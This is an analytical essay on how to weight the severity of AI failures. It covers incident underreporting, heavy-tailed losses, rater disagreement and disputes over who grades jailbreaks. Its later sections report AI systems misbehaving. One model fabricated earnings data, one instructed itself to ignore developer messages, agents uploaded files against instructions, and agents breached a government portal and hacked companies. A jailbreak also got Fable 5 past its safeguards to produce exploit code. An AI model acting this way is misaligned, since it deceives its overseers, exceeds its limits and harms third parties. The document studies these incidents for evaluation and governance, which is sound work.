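Companies that provide or use AI systems rarely report the harm themselves. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies must make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The comparison includes only incidents that somebody made public, so it can't show how many others there were.

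Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news coverage favors dramatic events. Reports are therefore not missing at random, which biases the average cost upward and makes failures look more dangerous than they are. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people a wrong dose and 10 of them die. If newspapers cover all 10 deaths and 10 of the harmless cases, the error appears to kill half of the people it affects, when the true rate is 1%.

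Incident records are still useful as a minimum, because total harm can't be lower than the harm already recorded. To estimate the average harm per failure, an evaluator would have to draw a random sample of wrong answers that a deployed model gave, then find out what happened to the people who received them. Zrelak and colleagues did something similar with hospital claims. Doing this for a model would be expensive and raise privacy problems, but I see no technical obstacle in health systems that already keep linked records.

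Reports also arrive late. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant that a local station had covered in October 2022. By the time the costs of a failure are known, the model behind it may be long out of use. Those costs can still inform a weight, because weights are assigned to types of failure rather than to models. A tenfold overdose of warfarin is as dangerous from a new chatbot as from an old one. Delay matters more for new kinds of failure, such as those of agents that move money, because there are few old cases to learn from.

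Diffuse harms are a harder problem. MIT says its scale rates individual incidents and so misses harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar gap in company filings, which disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to things like public information and democratic processes. One of their examples is a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets could count their lost visitors, but nobody's accounts include the harm to readers who no longer found the news. Better reporting of incidents won't fix this, so a score based on incident costs needs a separate measure for diffuse harm.

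### Harm that luck prevented

If severity means the harm that actually occurred, every failure in a safety test has a severity of zero. Even a model that recommends a lethal drug dose to an evaluator hurts nobody.

PSI 90 avoids this by giving every case of respiratory failure the same weight, 0.22, which is the average harm that follows such an event, even though most patients don't die because of it. An AI evaluation could likewise weight every tenfold overdose by the average harm that follows tenfold overdoses, whether or not a pharmacist caught the one in question. That average is lower because pharmacists catch some overdoses, so using it is fair only if the model will be used where pharmacists check its advice.

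Some incident schemes instead grade what could have happened. An older scale in the AI Incident Database defines critical harm to include cases where many people "were or were almost killed". This keeps near misses in the record, but raters have to imagine the outcome, as the radiologists did when they disagreed so badly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports agreement of 0.73 on the category of harm and 0.58 on whether to flag a worst case, in a sample of 150 from its 1,331 incidents involving children. The two figures use different statistics, so the gap only suggests that raters find worst cases harder to agree on.

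### A few very large losses

Averages are less reliable when a single case can change them a lot, as is often true of financial losses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a $25.6 million scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. If 99 other incidents cost $10,000 each, including the scam would raise the average from $10,000 to about $266,000. A severity weight based on these records would depend almost entirely on whether they included the scam.

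Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. A common model is the Pareto distribution:

**share of losses above x = (m ÷ x)^α**

Here m is the smallest loss and α determines how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 1.5, one loss in a thousand is more than 100 times the smallest. Halving the error in an average usually takes four times as much data, but it takes about eight times as much when α is 1.5. When α is 1 or less, the average never settles on a fixed value, however much data there is.

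Mengesha and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they counted conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Twelve database entries for 2025 gave a total of 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Six entries described individual people and three reported safety tests, so nearly all of the conversations probably come from the other three, which summarize many cases. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A cost per entry would mean very little here, since one entry can represent a single person or thousands.

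Each of the usual remedies has a drawback. A median is stable, but it does not reflect the rare disasters that severity weights are supposed to capture. Capping the largest losses has the same problem to a lesser degree. Fitting a curve to the large losses keeps them in, but the result then depends on the shape of the curve where there are the fewest cases. Physical harm is easier to handle when a wrong answer affects only one patient, because the worst outcome is usually that patient's death. Heavy tails are mainly a problem for financial losses, and for agents or weapons advice that could harm many people at once.

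Even without heavy tails, estimating how often a rare outcome happens requires following many people. Suppose researchers follow 200 people who received severely wrong medical advice, and 4 of them die because of it. The estimated death rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. If a 2% rate corresponds to a severe weight of 24, the plausible weights run from about 7 to 60. With the other weights at 1 and 8, Model B looks safer whenever the severe weight is below 18, which is within that range, so even this study couldn't settle which model to choose.

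Settlements, court awards and insurance payments put a dollar figure on a failure, but that figure is an imperfect measure of the harm. A settlement also reflects the strength of the evidence and what the defendant can afford, and an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. None of these amounts separates the harm the AI added from the harm that would have happened anyway. For example, the fraudsters behind the $25.6 million scam might have stolen some of the money without AI.

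### Testing other ratings against outcomes

Outcome data that are too sparse to set severity weights may still be good enough to test them. Software security has long done this, because defenders can observe which flaws attackers go on to exploit. CVSS, the rubric for rating software flaws, is based on expert judgment. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead uses data on past attacks to estimate, with daily updates, the probability that someone will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days.

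The two often disagree. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites research that found no clear correlation between them. It also describes a comparison of four scoring systems, including CVSS and EPSS, on 600 Microsoft flaws, in which only five flaws appeared in all four top-100 lists. That overlap is small, but it is more than the average of about 0.5 flaws that four random lists would share.

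Comparing CVSS with actual attacks is a better test than comparing it with EPSS, because EPSS is itself a forecast. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) reports that in published research, EPSS clearly beats CVSS on both efficiency, the share of prioritized flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage, the share of exploited flaws that defenders prioritize. EPSS has also improved as its developers added data. *SecScore* (2024) reports that its F1 score, which combines efficiency and coverage on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.299 in the first version to 0.728 in the third. However, *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* describes a test on 28,377 flaws in which EPSS, with a cutoff of 0.088, caught only 49% of the flaws it should have.

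These results show that CVSS is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. They are much weaker evidence about whether it measures severity, because exploitation concerns how often attacks happen rather than how much harm they do, and *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS doesn't estimate impact at all. A proper test of severity would check whether, among exploited flaws, those with higher scores led to larger losses.

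Researchers could run the same test on AI failures by taking ones that a panel or a judge has already graded, following the people affected, and comparing the average harm at each severity level. A few hundred cases might be enough to show whether "severe" failures do more harm than "moderate" ones, even if they were too few to show whether they do 3 times as much or 10 times as much.

### Legal thresholds and the price of a life

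Some laws already put numbers on severity. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, set the same threshold for a catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also play a specified part in the incident, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York doesn't count falls in share prices as property damage, so investors' losses are kept separate from harm to victims.

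If the threshold is treated as an exchange rate, 50 casualties equal $1 billion, or $20 million each. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the California bill set the threshold at 100 people and the same $1 billion, which implies $10 million each. The threshold would be a bad source of weights because it treats a death and a serious injury alike, and because legislators were presumably choosing round numbers rather than putting a price on lives.

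New York also requires developers to report less severe incidents, including a loss of control that injures just one person and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is injured. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the kind of harm, such as a person's death, and sets no minimum for the number of victims or the financial loss. Mengesha and colleagues object that the Act's definition still leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily consider serious. These legal definitions determine which incidents must be reported to a regulator, but not how much worse one reportable incident is than another. A single patient's death caused by a chatbot's advice falls far below the catastrophic threshold.

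PSI 90 measures harm relative to a death, which counts as 1, rather than in dollars, but it still has to trade one harm off against another. Its disutilities make four long stays in a nursing facility, or 100 readmissions, as bad as one death. They also depend on how long the patients are expected to live. Zrelak and colleagues assumed an average patient of 71 with eight years left, and the 0.0003 for a day in hospital is roughly one day divided by eight years. For someone with 50 years left, the same day would count about a sixth as much. Weights from Medicare patients therefore don't transfer directly to a chatbot with mostly young users.

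This scale doesn't cover stolen money. An evaluator who wants one score for a model that gives medical advice and also pays invoices must either decide how many dollars equal a death or report deaths and financial losses separately. Incident records can show how many deaths and how much lost money follow each type of failure, but not how people would trade one against the other. Zrelak and colleagues relied mostly on clinicians for that judgment, and they recommend that future panels include patients.

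## Weights set by the people exposed to the harm

There is a good case for asking the people who would suffer from a failure how much it should count. Specialists can judge better than the public how often a leaked medical record leads to someone losing a job, because that is a question of fact. But how bad it is to lose a job, compared with a broken wrist or a racist insult, depends on what people value. Experts have no special authority on that, even with better rubrics or more incident records.

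Scales written by experts already contain value judgments of this kind, often with little justification. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 AI experts rate 24 kinds of risk on a five-level severity scale. The top level begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which implies $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million under California's legal threshold. The "substantial" level begins at one casualty or $1 million, which implies ten times as much per casualty as the top level does per death. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across types of harm, and that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be equivalent to 100 million deaths rather than 1 million, a question that expertise in AI doesn't help settle.

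The same experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to these risks, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing them. So most of the people who write severity scales are not the ones who would be harmed.

### What lay people count besides deaths

Experts and the public mean different things by risk. *Rating the Risks* compared people's ratings of 25 activities and technologies with estimates of how many people each one killed in a year. The experts' ratings followed the death counts so closely that the researchers thought experts equated risk with annual deaths. Lay people's ratings were only moderately related to the counts. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) attributes much of the gap to other things the public weighs, such as dread and a lack of control, though some of it could come from not knowing the numbers.

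An AI agent that empties a bank account against its owner's orders may seem worse to people than a bad investment tip that loses the same sum. A weight based on incident costs would treat the two as equal. However, this research was about the risk of whole technologies, which combines how bad an accident is with how often it happens. It supports asking the public about severity, but it doesn't provide severity weights.

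### Fines for harmful content in eight countries

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, came closer to measuring weights. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users, about 200 each in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person saw a random 33 of 66 types of harmful post and said how much they would fine the poster and how much Facebook should spend to remove the post at once, with no limit on either amount. The researchers capped the highest 5% of answers, rescaled each person's answers to the same range, and averaged the two amounts to get a severity for each type of post in each country.

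No two of the eight countries produced the same ranking. Posts that sexualize minors and depictions of self-injury varied most, each with a gap of 45 places out of 66 between its highest and lowest rank. Marijuana sales, adult sexual activity and sexually explicit language each had a gap of 43. Vietnam and Indonesia ranked marijuana sales as more severe than other countries did, while Brazil and the US ranked them as less severe. Egypt ranked explicit language high and gun sales low. All eight countries ranked clickbait last or second to last.

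A gap of 45 places multiplies the severity by only about two in India and four in Vietnam. On the curves that Jiang and colleagues fitted, each step up the ranking adds about 1.5% to the severity in India and 3.1% in Vietnam. The 45-place difference is still comparable to the threefold difference between a moderate and a severe failure in NOHARM. With steps this small and only about 100 ratings per type in each country, chance alone can probably move an item several places.

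The amounts also need care when used as weights, because the rescaling sets each person's lowest answer to zero, which changes the ratios between their answers. If someone would fine three posts $100, $200 and $1,000, the third fine is five times the second before the rescaling and nine times the second after it.

### Safety ratings of chatbots

DICES is a dataset of safety ratings for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. For one part of it, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) recruited 123 people in the US, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, to each rate the same 350 conversations. They dropped 19 raters for careless work. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy.

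In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and a few gaps that large would appear by chance among 350 conversations. But the history of lynching is a plausible reason for this one.

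Differences between group averages are usually smaller. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which covers AI-generated images, average harm ratings ranged from 0.77 to 1.2 across demographic groups, on a scale from 0 to 4.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the best recent study of graded harm, had 100 people in the US each rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The content of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to combine. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Because people rated requests rather than a model's replies, the ratings are only indirect evidence of how people would grade the failures of current models.

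Raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range, and the countries in Jiang and colleagues' study also disagreed most about the middle of the ranking. This may partly be an artifact, because an item can average close to 0 or 100, or come first or last overall, only if nearly everyone puts it there.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) provides the widest evidence on differences between cultures. It reanalyzes eight datasets, including Jiang and colleagues' survey and a second part of DICES with raters in India and the US. On average, a rater's cultural zone accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters. That figure captures only whether a zone rates everything more harshly or leniently. If Egypt ranks explicit language higher and gun sales lower than the US does, the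 two differences can cancel out, so 5% doesn't mean that cultures nearly agree about severity.

A second analysis, of individual items, found that roughly 10% were probably unsafe to one cultural group and safe to the others. For example, all five raters from more traditional countries objected to an angry comment about the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from more secular countries did. Of the 990 DICES conversations, 130 fell into this class, and 107 of those were unsafe only to the group with more traditional values. The overall share drops to about 3% if the probability threshold is raised from 50% to 70%, so many of the cases are uncertain.

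### Telling noise from a difference in values

Low agreement among members of the public can mean that they answered carelessly or hold different values. Adding raters helps with carelessness but doesn't resolve differences in values.

Researchers can separate the causes by asking the same people to rate the same failures again after a delay, and by comparing agreement within groups to agreement between groups. The table gives the correlations for two imaginary surveys in which two groups rate several hundred failures twice, a month apart.

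| Whose ratings are compared | Survey 1 | Survey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people from different groups | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two people from the same group | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| One person, a month apart | 0.8 | 0.25 |

In both surveys, ratings from pairs of raters in different groups have a correlation of 0.2, so someone who checked only those pairs might call both surveys unreliable. But in Survey 1, 20% of the variation comes from a view that everyone shares, 30% from the group's view, 30% from a stable personal view, and only 20% from noise. In Survey 2, 75% comes from noise. (This assumes that the parts add up and that ratings vary equally in both groups.) With very many raters, the two groups' averages would agree almost perfectly in Survey 2, but their correlation in Survey 1 would never rise above 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4.

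Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn the comparison of groups into an index:

**group association = agreement within the group ÷ agreement with people outside it**

A value of 1 means that group membership makes no difference, whether agreement is high or low. Survey 1 would score 2.5 and Survey 2 would score 1. The researchers check whether a high value could be luck by shuffling the demographic labels among the raters many times and counting how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data. This check matters for DICES because its ethnic groups have only 13 to 25 members.

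The index can't distinguish personal views from noise, so the second round of ratings is necessary. Researchers almost never collect one. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported whether raters were consistent with their own earlier ratings. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error.

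When people rate the same items twice, their disagreements with each other look stable in some studies and like noise in others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI responses were. Different people's overall ratings correlated at only 0.47, but when raters saw the same pairs again much later, their answers moved by an average of just 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, which suggests stable disagreement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, and their new scores agreed better with each other than with their own earlier ones. Much of their original disagreement was therefore probably noise, although the sample deliberately included texts on which they had differed widely, and such gaps tend to shrink on a second rating. Neither study concerns harm.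 A closer case is the security analysts who changed their own CVSS ratings, which showed considerable noise.

In *PluriHarms*, GPT-5 predicted a person's harm ratings with an average error of 19.5 points out of 100 after seeing 100 of that person's other ratings. The error was 25.6 points when it saw the averages of everyone's ratings instead. This is indirect evidence that some of the disagreement between people is stable, since pure noise can't be predicted. Part of the improvement may come from learning how harshly each person rates, which reveals little about their values.

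People can also disagree consistently because some of them are wrong about the facts. Someone who believes that a tenfold overdose of warfarin is harmless will rate it as mild each time they are asked. Researchers can check for this by telling everyone what the failure usually leads to and asking again, and if the disagreement disappears, it was about facts.

### Objections to asking the public

Lay people do get technical harms wrong. In a 1987 study that Bostrom describes in *Risk Perceptions*, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, near the top of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and chemical waste first. Lay people are likely to misjudge AI harms too. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of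 960 people in the US, found that participants could name many risks, but that people can use AI competently without knowing about the harms that arise from how companies develop it.

DICES seems to show the same weakness. Safety experts and the majority of lay raters disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations, and in most of those cases the experts chose unsafe and the lay raters chose safe. But these experts also write the company's guidelines, which cover things like taking political sides and promoting brands, so some of the gap may come from rules that lay raters don't care about rather than from dangers they missed. Where people have missed a danger, the remedy is to explain the consequences before asking them for a rating.

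A majority can also discount harm to a minority. At the rates in the lynching example, only about 39% of a panel of 90 White and 10 Black raters would call the chatbot's reply unsafe, so the panel's majority rating would be safe. In the more balanced DICES pool, 61 of 104 raters called it unsafe. Outsiders can also rate harm higher than the targeted group does. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content targeting Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

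One option is to give the most say to the people a failure targets. Another is to use the rating of whichever group objects most, but Saakyan and colleagues warn that this could lead to censorship and to models that refuse too much. They also asked Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to imagine each group's view, and neither consistently beat predicting "unsafe" every time. Asking a model is therefore not a reliable substitute for asking the groups themselves, though larger models might do better.

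Averaging can also produce weights that nobody holds. Suppose half the public favors weights of 1:4:8 and the other half 1:8:30. The first half would consider Model B safer, by 76 to 100, and the second half would prefer Model A, by 140 to 188. The average weights, 1:6:19, favor Model A by 120 to 132, and a reader who saw only that result would not know that half the public would consider Model B safer. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing a score for each group's weights, but then each model no longer has a single score.

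### Experts estimate the harm and the public weighs it

One compromise is for experts to estimate what a failure leads to, using incident records where they exist, and for the public to decide how bad each outcome is. The calculation is the same as for PSI 90's harm weights, except that it uses the public's values instead of clinicians'.

Suppose a chatbot reveals a user's psychiatric diagnosis to an employer. Experts estimate that 10% of such users lose their job and 30% face months of hostility at work. On a scale where a trivial error counts as 1, a public panel rates losing the job at 200 and the hostility at 50. The severity weight is then 0.1 × 200 + 0.3 × 50, or 35. If a second panel gives job loss the same rating but rates the hostility at 150, the weight becomes 65, and readers can see that the panels disagree about how bad the hostility is, not how often it happens.

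Experts still influence the weights under this division, because they choose which outcomes to list. If they leave out humiliation, it gets a weight of zero, whatever the public thinks of it. The scale that Saeri and colleagues used had no category for harm to AI systems or animals, and experts struggled to fit risks to AI welfare into it. Insults are even harder to handle this way, since much of the harm is the offense itself and there may be no later outcome for experts to estimate.

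People also disagree about whether dread should count toward severity. If a panel gives more weight to a death caused by an agent that ignored its orders than to one caused by a wrong dose, an expert who counts deaths will see this as a bias to correct. The panel might answer that losing control of a machine is bad in itself, and more data on outcomes can't settle that disagreement.

There is also no agreement on whose values to use or how to ask for them. Patients are an obvious choice for weighting failures in medical advice, but a chatbot with users in eight countries has no single public to ask. The wording of the question also matters. Jiang and colleagues asked people to fine whoever posted the content, and a fine reflects blame as well as harm. When a chatbot leaks a diagnosis, there is no malicious author to punish, so a panel asked to set compensation for the victim might choose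 quite different weights.

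## Who can push a severity rating up or down

Most of the raters described so far had nothing to gain from a particular rating. That changes when a rating determines whether a company can sell its product. In June 2026, a leading AI model was off the market for almost three weeks because of a disagreement about how severe one jailbreak was.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only a small group of trusted partners could use it. Fable came with much stronger safeguards and was open to everyone.

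Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then got past the safeguards and had Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of this and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

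Anthropic thought the finding was minor. When the order came, it said in a statement that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak and that other models had the same capability. When it later tested this, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

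The government considered the jailbreak a national security matter. According to Fortune (2026), officials feared that hostile actors could get around the models' guardrails. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the administration also said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". That is a reason to believe the jailbreak was real, but it doesn't show how much an attacker could have done with it.

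Outside researchers didn't settle the jailbreak's severity either. CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote on June 26 that it was still contested. CNAS attributed jailbreaks to Amazon and several other companies, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call the jailbreak "alleged" and narrow, but they argue that narrow jailbreaks can still be dangerous in areas such as cyberattacks.

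Anthropic's tests are fairly good evidence about the output Amazon obtained. However, Anthropic ran them itself, and five of the eight comparison models it names are its own. The tests also don't fully answer the government's broader worry about what else someone might get out of a model with Mythos's abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong, but that is not a judgment about this jailbreak.

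### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Soon after Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
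| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with common tools | Even experts can work much faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skill and many attempts | Works almost at once |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

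The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (only informational) to CJS-4 (critical). In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell's (2026) example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks, and the example of a CJS-0 is a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials.

Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each one several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores fits this, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. If each point doubled the danger, one more point on each of two axes would make a jailbreak four times as dangerous. Because "several times" is not an exact figure, anyone who wants severity weights from the scale has to choose the multiplier. If each level is three times as serious as the last, a CJS-4 counts as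 much as 27 CJS-1s, and if it is five times as serious, as much as 125.

Two rules limit what a grader can do. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a harmless trick could score points for being public, broad and easy to use. The grader also can't lower the calculated level, but can raise it, for instance when the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or when no fix is likely soon.

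The floor stops a company from arguing a critical finding down to medium after it has been scored, but it doesn't stop the company from influencing the scores. A developer who wants a low level would do best to argue that the capability gain is 0 rather than 1, because a zero overrides all the other scores. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, so it would probably have been rated CJS-0. The zero rule is defensible, but Anthropic published it after the dispute, and it favors Anthropic's side.

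A reporter can also raise the discoverability score by publishing the technique, and a developer can keep it low by having the reporter sign a secrecy agreement. The score correctly reflects the risk in both cases, since more attackers can use a public technique. But discoverability and ease of weaponization mostly measure how likely an attack is, not how bad it would be. They are useful for deciding what to fix first, but including them in a weighted total could count frequency twice.

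### Log4Shell and the choice of baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how much the level depends on what attackers can already do. Log4Shell was a flaw in a common piece of logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbroken model that found it then would have given attackers a large capability gain. A jailbroken model that does essentially the same thing today gives them no gain, because every scanner detects the flaw, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

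This is a reasonable way to measure added harm. PSI 90, the hospital measure, likewise counts only the deaths beyond those expected among similar patients. This method works less well when several models fail in the same way. Suppose attackers can jailbreak any of ten models into helping with an attack that no other tool makes possible. Each model adds nothing beyond what the other nine provide, so a grader could give all ten jailbreaks a zero even though attackers have gained a great deal.

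A moving baseline also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Suppose Model B's four severe failures all involve finding software flaws for attackers, and another company then releases a free model that finds the same flaws. If those failures now count as zero, B's total under weights of 1:8:24 drops from 164 to 68, below Model A's 140, though B hasn't changed. To prevent this, an evaluator can publish the list of tools in the baseline, fix its date, and rescore old results whenever the list changes.

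### Who owns the scale

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, and says the proposed system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft.

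A common scale would be an improvement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, at present, a jailbreak that one developer puts in its top category might hardly interest another. But Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that if the companies a scale rates also run it, it will have the same credibility problem as software vendors that score their own flaws.

The newsletter favors moving the work to an organization such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The companies would still be involved, because the project's founding members include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. But US government agencies and MIT are also founding members, so the companies would presumably have less control than in their own forum. The newsletter's author is a founding member too, so isn't neutral about where the scale belongs.

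### Developers grading their own incidents

Jailbreaks are usually reported by someone outside the company, who can object to a low severity rating. When a model misbehaves inside the company that built it, outsiders may not know about the failure and so can't object to its rating.

OpenAI disclosed six incidents on September 16, 2026, most of them of this kind. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that one model looked for exposed access keys in public code, tried to use disposable email accounts, and finally made up earnings data that it couldn't find. OpenAI also found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had instructed itself to ignore developer messages. In another case, agents uploaded a workbook to public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files. The earliest incident happened about eleven months before the disclosure.

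OpenAI also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to disclose the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior leadership.

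This procedure is better than leaving each case to whoever is in charge, and OpenAI says it leans toward disclosure when an incident's significance is unclear. But the procedure sorts incidents by how long they take to investigate, which is a weak indicator of severity. The company's own leaders also decide the final appeal. If they decide against disclosure, the incident effectively gets a weight of zero in anyone else's score.

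*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes slow disclosures even where outsiders were affected. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took almost two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. No known case of an agent breaking out of its intended limits has clearly met the reporting thresholds in US state laws, so the companies have had a lot of discretion over disclosure.

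A company can report an incident late without having played it down. OpenAI apologized for its handling of the Australian case and said it should have shared early findings before completing its investigation. Developers also have advantages as graders because they have the logs and know what the model was supposed to do.

Developers still have incentives to give low severity ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and that a written record of a serious risk could help someone sue them for negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that a jailbreak had produced detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

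### Reporters, vendors and the US vulnerability database

People who report flaws have the opposite incentive, because a high grade improves their reputation and may bring more money if the reward depends on severity. Some will therefore overstate the severity of what they find. 0DIN, a company with a bug bounty program for AI, uses a scoring framework to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month. A fixed framework makes it harder to get a higher grade by arguing, but reporters can learn which features earn points and emphasize those.

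Not paying people who report jailbreaks removes their financial motive to exaggerate severity, but it also removes a reason to report. Anthropic's reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic has warned that people without a well-paid legitimate channel may sell jailbreaks on the black market.

Someone who reports a failure can also be a competitor of the model's developer. Amazon builds its own AI models, reported the Fable jailbreak, and is now helping to write the severity scale. There's no sign that Amazon exaggerated, but a grading process shouldn't have to rely on competitors choosing not to.

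Software security has dealt with conflicts of this kind for decades. Vendors often score the flaws in their own products, and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog, has often published a separate score for the same flaw. Both use CVSS, where one different answer can be enough to change the severity level. Take a flaw that lets an attacker read, alter and block all of a system's data over a network. Version 3.1 gives these scores:

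| What the attacker needs | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No account and no action by the victim | 9.8 | Critical |
| An ordinary user account | 8.8 | High |
| An ordinary user account and a click by the victim | 8.0 | High |

A vendor benefits from every added condition that lowers a flaw's rating, because a critical flaw alarms customers more than a high one. But the vendor also knows the product best, while the database's analysts work mainly from public information and may have to assume the worst when details are missing. A lower score from the vendor could therefore reflect self-interest, better knowledge, or noise, since analysts don't always give the same flaw the same CVSS rating twice.

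If a vendor scored 100 flaws lower than the database did and only ten higher, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. To tell whether the vendor was acting out of self-interest or knew more about the flaws, someone could give its technical details to analysts with no stake in the result. If their scores dropped to match the vendor's, the vendor was probably right.

### Choosing weights after the results

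A developer can also improve a score without disputing any grades. It could, for example, train its model to use a confident tone or add polite disclaimers, which can sway model judges even though they are unrelated to harm.

The weights themselves are even easier to manipulate if they can be chosen after the results are in. Model A's vendor could pick 1:8:24, Model B's vendor could pick 1:2:3, and each could cite published research that used its weights. Wu and colleagues also chose NOHARM's weights by looking at how the models ranked, though they wanted a stable ranking, not a particular winner. A reader who saw only the final weights couldn't tell which motive was behind them.

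Setting the weights before testing prevents this only if whoever sets them doesn't already know how the models will do. Developers test their models privately, so Model A's developer would know that it makes many mild mistakes and no severe ones, and could argue for steep weights long before the official test. It would be better for someone with no model in the comparison to choose the weights.

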